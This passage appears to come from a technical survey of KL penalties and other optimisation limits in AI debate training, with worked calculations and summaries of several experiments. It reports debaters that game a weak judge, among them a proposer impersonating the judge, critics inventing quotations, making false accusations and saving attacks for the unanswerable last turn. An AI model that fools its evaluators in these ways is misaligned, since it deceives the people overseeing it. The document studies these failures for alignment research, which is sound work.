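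Most reinforcement learning of language models has no opponent. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) explains that the KL term in that setting is meant to keep training stable and protect against flaws in the reward. Those flaws matter less when a program checks the answers, and practice in reasoning training has split. DAPO drops the KL term, while ProRL keeps it and periodically resets the reference model. The success of such recipes is weak evidence about whether debate can do without the penalty. A model solving mathematics problems has a fixed target, so it can't get caught in a cycle of adapting to an opponent, and a program that compares final answers is harder to mislead than a judge.

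### Long texts and a learned judge

In Cen and colleagues' bound, the number of updates grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of options. At τ = 0.01, bringing D down to 0.01 takes up to about 1,400 updates when each debater has 100 options, and about 2,800 when the options are all 500-token texts over a vocabulary of 100,000. But each update requires the exact win probability of every option, whereas debate training gets one verdict for each text it samples. Sokota and colleagues also tried learning from sampled outcomes by dividing the reward by the probability of the chosen option. That works for a table with 50 rows, but a 500-token text might have a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, so debaters have to generalise from similar texts. The convergence proofs don't cover the errors this introduces.

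*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analyses the problem in terms of regret. It assumes that a debater can call on an oracle that finds the best reply to everything its opponent has played so far. With exact best replies, regret can still grow with the square root of the number of texts, which is too large to be practical. If the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing, regret grows only with the logarithm of that number. The noise smooths the debater's choices much as an entropy bonus does, and in small debate experiments it improved the outcome in some settings. But low regret brings only the history of play close to equilibrium, so the last debater could still be anywhere on the loop.

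Removing the penalty at all calls for caution, because the judge can be fooled. Against a fixed opponent, each reset of the reference model multiplies the odds of a given text by the same factor, so settling k times at strength τ gives the same policy as settling once at τ/k. Suppose the original reference model would write some misleading text once in a million attempts, and that text wins 50 percentage points more often than anything else because it fools the judge. At τ = 0.1, the debater writes it 0.015% of the time after the first stage, 2% after the second and 77% after the third. Board games such as Stratego don't have this problem, because their rules always identify the real winner.

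A developer could reset the reference for only one side. In the proposer-critic game, the critic's penalty caused most of the loss of honesty, so repeatedly resetting the critic's reference while keeping the proposer's fixed brings correct solutions back to 70%, with careful checks at 28%. The proposer then stays close to the kind of text the judge evaluates reliably, but the critic no longer does. This is therefore worth trying only where the judge can recognise misleading critiques more easily than misleading solutions.

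## What have debate training experiments shown about these terms?

Debate training experiments have shown that a word limit can keep the critic from overwhelming the judge. They have shown much less about KL penalties. Some runs used one, but no published work appears to report a comparison of several KL coefficients. The best evidence on penalty strength comes from experiments that limit optimisation in other ways, and it suggests that such limits help when the judge has weaknesses a debater can exploit.

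### Word limits and the dominant critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each debate. The debaters' rewards never depended on the correct answers, but the researchers could use those answers to check how often the proposer was right.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
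|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge and a critic with a word limit | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first method and the last. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising. The proposer had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. Accuracy stayed near its peak when the proposer was trained with a critic.

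That result depended on the word limit. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without one. One would expect this once the critic wins almost every debate, because the proposer then loses whether its solution is good or bad, and its reward no longer distinguishes the two.

The exact word limit mattered less than having one. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar training curves and peak accuracy, although one run per limit can't reveal small differences. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated the debate. Kenton and colleagues don't report the penalty per excess word, so the experiment doesn't show how steep the penalty should be. Other settings may also have changed between the preliminary and final runs.

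A word limit doesn't make the critic honest. Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to reply in under 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem. Letting the proposer give a rebuttal made the judge's verdicts more accurate and restored the proposer's accuracy almost to its level with the standard judge. But the proposer now had the last word, and it filled its rebuttals with capital letters and accusations.

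The critic caused worse problems in a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss. The experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct on a standard set of mathematics problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as one of two judges. Each turn could run to 768 tokens, or nearly 600 words. The proposer's accuracy rose during training, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh language. In the four-turn version, the critic first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

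The longer critiques fit Kenton and colleagues' warning about unrestricted critics, but they may not be the cause. Another difference Kenton and colleagues point to is that the starting model could already solve most of the problems, so the critic had few real errors to find. The concurrent experiment also illustrates that the proposer can learn to solve problems even when the critic exploits the judge. This works even if the judge rejects most correct solutions, as long as it is more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one.

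In these experiments, the debater who speaks last tends to behave worst. A misleading solution gets a critique, and a misleading critique may get a rebuttal, but nobody answers the final turn, so the only checks on it are the judge and any limit placed on that turn.

### Format rules and an extra score

Kenton and colleagues kept the format penalty of −1 in every run, so their debates don't show what difference it makes. They also tested a stricter format without a critic. The proposer had to write its solution as numbered steps, each with a limited number of characters, and lost some reward for each violation. Its accuracy peaked below that of the ordinary single-player runs and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the rules diverted effort from the mathematics. The test changed the prompt as well as the reward, so it doesn't separate the penalty's effect from that of the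 format itself.

The clearest test of an added reward term dates from 2023, when Anthropic trained fine-tuned versions of Claude 2 to argue for opposite answers to reading-comprehension questions. The debaters could read the whole passage, but the judge could read only quotations from it. Neither debater saw the other's argument. Each debater was rewarded with the difference between the judge's logits for the two answers, signed so that one debater gained what the other lost. Each also received a score for its own text from a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a piece of writing.

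These scores were separable terms, so the game was still strategically zero-sum. Further experiments showed that the extra score was unnecessary, because results were qualitatively similar without it. Anthropic gives no numbers for this comparison, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic also let debaters quote as much of the passage as they liked. It would have added a penalty or a stricter rule if quotation had risen sharply, but the amount stayed roughly constant. The training was short, with results reported up to step 50. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over those steps, but Anthropic was training the judge too, so the improvement doesn't show that the debaters' arguments became more helpful.

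### A check for cycling

The win rate in self-play can stay steady before training has settled, because both debaters could be changing at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested each version of the proposer against critics from the same point in the training run and from points 5% of the run earlier and later.

Later proposers did better against the same critic for roughly the first 40% of training, and later critics did better against the same proposer for about the first 25%. After that, neither side improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

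The loop in the earlier proposer-critic game would have produced a different pattern. Each debater in that loop moves towards a better reply to its opponent's current policy, so at every point a slightly later proposer would do better against the current critic. The check is good evidence against a large cycle of this kind, although noise could hide a small one.

The check doesn't show what kept training stable. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the single-player value, but in the proposer-critic game, smaller steps alone don't stop the debaters from cycling. Their algorithm may include a KL penalty that damps the cycle, or this debate may have an equilibrium in which neither debater needs to randomise, so that training settles without a penalty. The check also doesn't measure exploitability, because every opponent came from the same run. An opponent trained specifically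 to beat the final proposer might still do much better.

### Training runs with a KL penalty

Kenton and colleagues use a proprietary algorithm and don't report a KL coefficient, but their results allow a rough estimate of how strong any KL penalty could have been. In the runs without a critic, almost every solution contained the impersonation trick by 60% of the way through training. Suppose the starting model used the trick in one solution out of 10,000, and "almost every" means 99%. The odds of the trick would then have grown by a factor of about 990,000, or e^13.8. Under a KL penalty with coefficient τ, the best response multiplies the odds by exp(Δ/τ), where Δ is the gain in win probability. Since Δ can't exceed 1, τ was at most 1/13.8, or about 0.07. If the trick raised the win probability by 0.3, τ was at most about 0.02.

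Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They instructed the proposer to give wrong answers, which greatly reduced its initial accuracy. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at a similar level to before. In most implementations the reference model receives the same prompt as the model in training, so a KL penalty would have pulled the proposer towards wrong answers. Any such penalty must have been weak compared with the advantage of being correct.

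The concurrent experiment with Qwen used a plain policy-gradient method, and its description includes no KL term. A stronger KL penalty might have slowed the critic's shift to harsh language, but the experiment didn't test this.

#### A prover that barely moved

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used a KL penalty only on the prover. They built a version of prover-estimator debate for questions about long passages, starting both roles from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model. They trained the prover with GRPO and penalised it for diverging from its starting model. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities by minimising the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 if a claim is true, 0 if false). Larger language models decided which claims were true.

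The estimator's objective was therefore not to minimise the prover's reward, so the game was not zero-sum even without the penalty. Its equilibrium may also differ from the one in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

During training, the prover's divergence from its starting model stayed flat, its average reward was mostly negative, and the estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%. Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work at equilibrium may not be learnable by gradient-based training, and they argue that scale alone does not explain the failure.

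A strong KL penalty could keep a prover close to its starting model. Suppose one way of breaking up a claim earned 0.2 more reward than an equally common alternative. To hold the KL divergence to 0.01 nats, the penalty coefficient τ would have to be about 0.7, which is very strong for rewards of that size. Guan and Hou don't report the coefficient, so they could have used a penalty this strong.

The prover would probably have changed little even without a KL penalty, because it received few updates and little useful feedback. In the main setup, it could be updated only once every five iterations, for at most 100 iterations, so it received no more than 20 updates. The truth labels were noisy and correlated only weakly with correctness. The prover also wrote subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator often gave probabilities near 50% even though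 it had the passage. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, but the larger one ran for only 120 iterations, which took four days.

Running the same setup with the penalty set to zero would help separate these causes, because if the divergence still stayed flat, the penalty could not be responsible. As it stands, the experiment provides weak evidence against prover-estimator debate and almost no evidence about KL penalties.

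#### An effective penalty strength for DPO

Arnesen and colleagues report enough detail to calculate the penalty strength. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate reading-comprehension questions, again with the passage hidden from the judge. After training, debaters won 67% of debates against other checkpoints, up from 31% at the start, and the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher.

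Their method is a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts instead of on individual rewards. For each pair, the debater writes two speeches, y₀ and y₁, for the same side at the same point in the debate. Their rewards, r₀ and r₁, are the judge's expected confidence in that side after each speech. Training then adjusts the policy π towards

β {log [π(y₀)/ρ(y₀)] − log [π(y₁)/ρ(y₁)]} = γ (r₀ − r₁).

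Here β is the KL coefficient and γ sets how strongly a difference in reward should count. If the policy fits this equation for every pair, then

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(γ r(y)/β).

This is the familiar best response with τ = β/γ. Arnesen and colleagues used β = 0.5 and γ = 7 for debate, so τ was about 0.07, ignoring a small extra term that favours the better speech. The coefficient of 0.5 can't be compared directly with DeepSeekMath's 0.04 because the two multiply different quantities.

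At τ = 0.07, a speech that raises the judge's confidence by 0.2 becomes about 16 times as likely relative to the alternatives. It becomes the usual choice only if the reference model already writes it at least about 6% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues trained for two rounds but started both from the same model, so the second round didn't loosen this restriction as resetting the reference model would.

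They chose γ after a brief search over settings. Changing γ while β stays fixed changes τ, so a search over γ also tries different penalty strengths. They report only the values they chose, which were 7 for debate and 10 for consultancy, where a single model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. Their search may be the closest published debate training has come to a sweep of the KL penalty.

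Arnesen and colleagues do report one comparison with an extreme setting, ordinary DPO, which uses only the information that one speech was better than the other. They note that this amounts to setting γ to infinity, which makes τ zero. Models trained on graded rewards beat the ordinary DPO model, winning 71% of debates when the reward was the logit of the judge's confidence and 67% when it was the log. These wins don't clearly favour a penalty, because ordinary DPO also treats a difference of 0.01 in confidence the same as a difference of 0.5, so it learns more from noise. Winning more debates also doesn't show that a model is more honest.

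The same tests compared the three ways of converting confidence into a reward. Against the model trained on raw confidence, the model trained on the logit won 42% of debates and the model trained on the log won 41%. Because the researchers adjusted γ to give the preferred speeches the same total weight under each method, the difference came from the shape of the reward and not its size.

A log-confidence reward breaks the zero-sum structure that a logit reward preserves, but the two performed almost equally well. This is a weak test of whether the structure matters, because each model had only one round of training on debates generated by the starting model, and so learned to improve against a fixed opponent. A difference in equilibrium would appear only after the debaters had repeatedly adapted to each other.

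### Best-of-n as a KL budget

A simpler way to limit optimisation is best-of-n sampling: write n texts and keep the one that scores highest. The selected text comes from a new distribution, and its divergence from the original one has a known limit. Rank all possible texts from worst to best and write u for a text's position, from 0 to 1. Best-of-n makes a text at position u up to n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the log of that ratio over the selected texts gives

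KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n,

with equality when no single text has a noticeable share of the probability and there are no ties. The limit is 0 for n = 1, about 1.4 nats for n = 10 and about 2.0 for n = 20.

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment used this method to imitate debate training without updating any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B judged every pair. The researchers could then calculate how the proposer and critic would perform with different values of n. The main results cover 28 questions in competitive programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, chosen because Sonnet often got them wrong.

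Without a critic, selecting solutions against the judge raised the proposer's win rate on the programming questions but lowered its accuracy. Adding an adversarial critic reversed this drop and also helped with formal proofs. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. Adding a rebuttal further improved accuracy on the programming questions and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs.

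Giving the critic its own divergence budget made almost no difference to the proposer's average accuracy, which was about the same with best-of-10 selection of the critic (up to 1.4 nats) as with an unselected critic (zero). Restricting only the critic did a great deal of harm in the earlier proposer-critic game, but that critic's reference model rarely checked anything. Arcadia Alignment's prompts told the critic to look for specific errors and forbade it to concede, so even without selection this critic already did much of what a critic needs to do.

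The average hides differences between questions. One programming problem asked for the expected length of a random walk on a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the example in the question. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and wrongly concluded that the formula fitted them all, which left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. A stronger critique pointed out that the formula gives 6 for two arms of length one, and the proposer's chance fell to zero. That critique said the correct value was 4, when it is 5, but the case still refutes the formula.

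Selection helps most when such a refutation is uncommon but not extremely rare. Best-of-10 selection can raise the critic's rate of finding one from 5% to 40%, but only from 0.1% to 1%. On one question in the study, even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, and stronger selection made the proposer less accurate.

Arcadia Alignment cautions that its method couldn't detect small benefits from optimising the critic, and that a better critic might be more valuable if the proposer were optimised more strongly. A follow-up analysis found that extra critiques helped mainly by making the average more reliable, except on programming questions with a rebuttal, where selecting the most damaging critiques also helped. The method, best-of-n sampling, also treats every question separately. In real training, a debater that learns a trick on one question can use it on all the others, so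 best-of-n sampling may underestimate how quickly debaters learn to exploit a judge.

### Limiting the search in image debates

An August 2026 experiment varied the amount of optimisation much more widely, using an updated version of Irving and colleagues' pixel game. The judge, a small classifier, had to identify an image from 4 of its 36 square sections. In consultancy, one agent named a class and chose all four sections. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four and tried to lower the judge's confidence in the named class. Both agents searched exhaustively for their best moves, so differences in training could not affect the results.

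The researchers limited the agents with quantilisers. A quantiliser ranks the available options and samples at random from the best fraction q of them under some starting distribution. This makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the starting distribution, and the divergence from that distribution is log(1/q) when the fraction is exact. Choosing from the best quarter gives a divergence of about 1.4 nats, the same as best-of-10 sampling. There are 58,905 ways to choose four sections from 36, so a consultant that always picks the best combination has a divergence of log 58,905, or about 11 nats.

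With a fixed judge, more optimisation made the consultant less honest. Across six versions of the image datasets, the share of images for which it named the true class fell by between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points when it chose the best sections instead of random ones. In debate, the change in this share ranged from a fall of 4.0 points to a rise of 1.8 points. The opponent's choices made it harder for the first agent to rely on rare combinations of sections that fooled the classifier.

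In consultancy, by contrast, the judge's own accuracy rose at first on five of the six datasets, because the consultant was choosing more informative sections, and then fell as the consultant began to exploit the judge's errors. Accuracy peaked 78% to 95% of the way to full optimisation. One would hope to use this pattern to set a KL penalty that gives a debater enough freedom to find better evidence but not enough to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

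Restraining the agents helped because the judge was kept fixed. When the researchers trained the judge on the evidence that optimised agents chose, consultancy was about as accurate as debate. On handwritten digits, for example, a judge that could see the named class scored 94.4% with consultancy and 94.1% with the best debate format in which the opponent could not copy that class at the outset. A developer who can keep correcting the judge therefore has less need to restrain the debaters, but correcting the judge requires knowing the true answers to enough questions.

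Quantilisers and best-of-n sampling are imperfect substitutes for a KL penalty because they treat rare texts differently. Consider a text that the reference model writes once in 10,000 attempts, and give each method the same budget of 1.4 nats:

| Method | Highest possible frequency of the rare text |
|---|---|
| Quantiliser choosing from the best 25% | 0.04% |
| Best-of-10 sampling | 0.1% |
| Any policy within 1.4 nats of the reference model | 21% |

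A KL penalty limits only the average log ratio, so a debater can use much of the allowed divergence on one rare text. Experiments with the other two methods therefore overstate how strongly a KL penalty would suppress a rare trick or a rare honest argument.

### The case for staying near the reference model

When a debater can fool the judge, the equilibrium without penalties may itself be dishonest, in which case training that gets closer to it makes the answers worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will exploit its flaws unless something prevents it. A KL penalty is one possible safeguard.

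Suppose that a proposer's reference model writes correct solutions half the time and ordinary wrong ones almost all the rest. Once in 10,000 attempts it writes a trick that fools the judge. Against the current critic, correct solutions win 70% of debates, ordinary wrong ones 30% and the trick 95%. The proposer's best response depends on τ:

| Penalty strength (τ) | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Trick |
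|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 0.06% |
| 0.07 | 99% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.03 | 55% | under 0.001% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 2% | under 0.001% | 98% |

At first, lowering the penalty makes the proposer more accurate, because correct solutions beat ordinary wrong ones. Below about 0.07, accuracy falls because the trick's higher win rate begins to outweigh its rarity. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, accuracy also rose and then fell as training continued, so stopping early can partly replace a penalty.

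Choosing τ is hard for the same reason as choosing when to stop. The proposer's win rate rises with each row of the table, from 50% to about 95%, so it can't be used to detect a fall in accuracy. A developer would have to measure accuracy on questions with known answers and hope that the same τ works for questions without them.

### Rare honest arguments

The penalty protects against the trick because the reference model produces the correct solution much more often. On hard questions, the correct solution may be rare too, and the same penalty then suppresses the honest argument along with the trick, as in the earlier calculation for rare arguments.

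Write p for how often the reference model produces each kind of text and u for how often that text wins. The correct solution is more common than the trick only if

τ > (u_correct − u_trick) / log(p_trick / p_correct),

where both the numerator and the denominator are negative in this example. It is more common than ordinary wrong solutions only if

τ < (u_correct − u_wrong) / log(p_wrong / p_correct),

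when wrong solutions are the more common kind in the reference model. With the win rates from the table and the trick still at one in 10,000, the usable range of τ shrinks as correct solutions become rarer:

| Correct solutions in the reference model | τ must be above | τ must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.029 | No limit |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.054 | 0.087 |
| 0.1% | 0.109 | 0.058 |

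In the last row, no value of τ meets both conditions. A penalty weak enough for correct solutions to outnumber ordinary mistakes also lets the trick outnumber correct solutions. Even in the row above, only about 59% of solutions are correct at the best value, τ = 0.07.

A critic can solve this problem, but a penalty can't. If the critic exposes the trick often enough to reduce its win rate from 95% to 60%, the trick does worse than a correct solution. τ then has no lower limit, and any value below 0.058 makes correct solutions the most common kind, even in the last row. This fits the result when Kenton and colleagues added a critic: the proposer stopped using the impersonation trick, and accuracy held up as training continued.

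The critic's own tricks are harder to deal with when nobody replies to them, and some are common. Language models readily write long, emphatic critiques, for example. Suppose that the critic's reference model does so 30% of the time, and that these critiques win 20 percentage points more often than short ones. To keep them below half of all critiques, τ would have to be above 0.24. At τ = 0.24, a decisive refutation that the reference model writes 1% of the time, and that wins 60 points more often than the alternatives, would appear in only about 11% of critiques. A word limit penalises long critiques directly, and the critic can still use the refutation if it fits.
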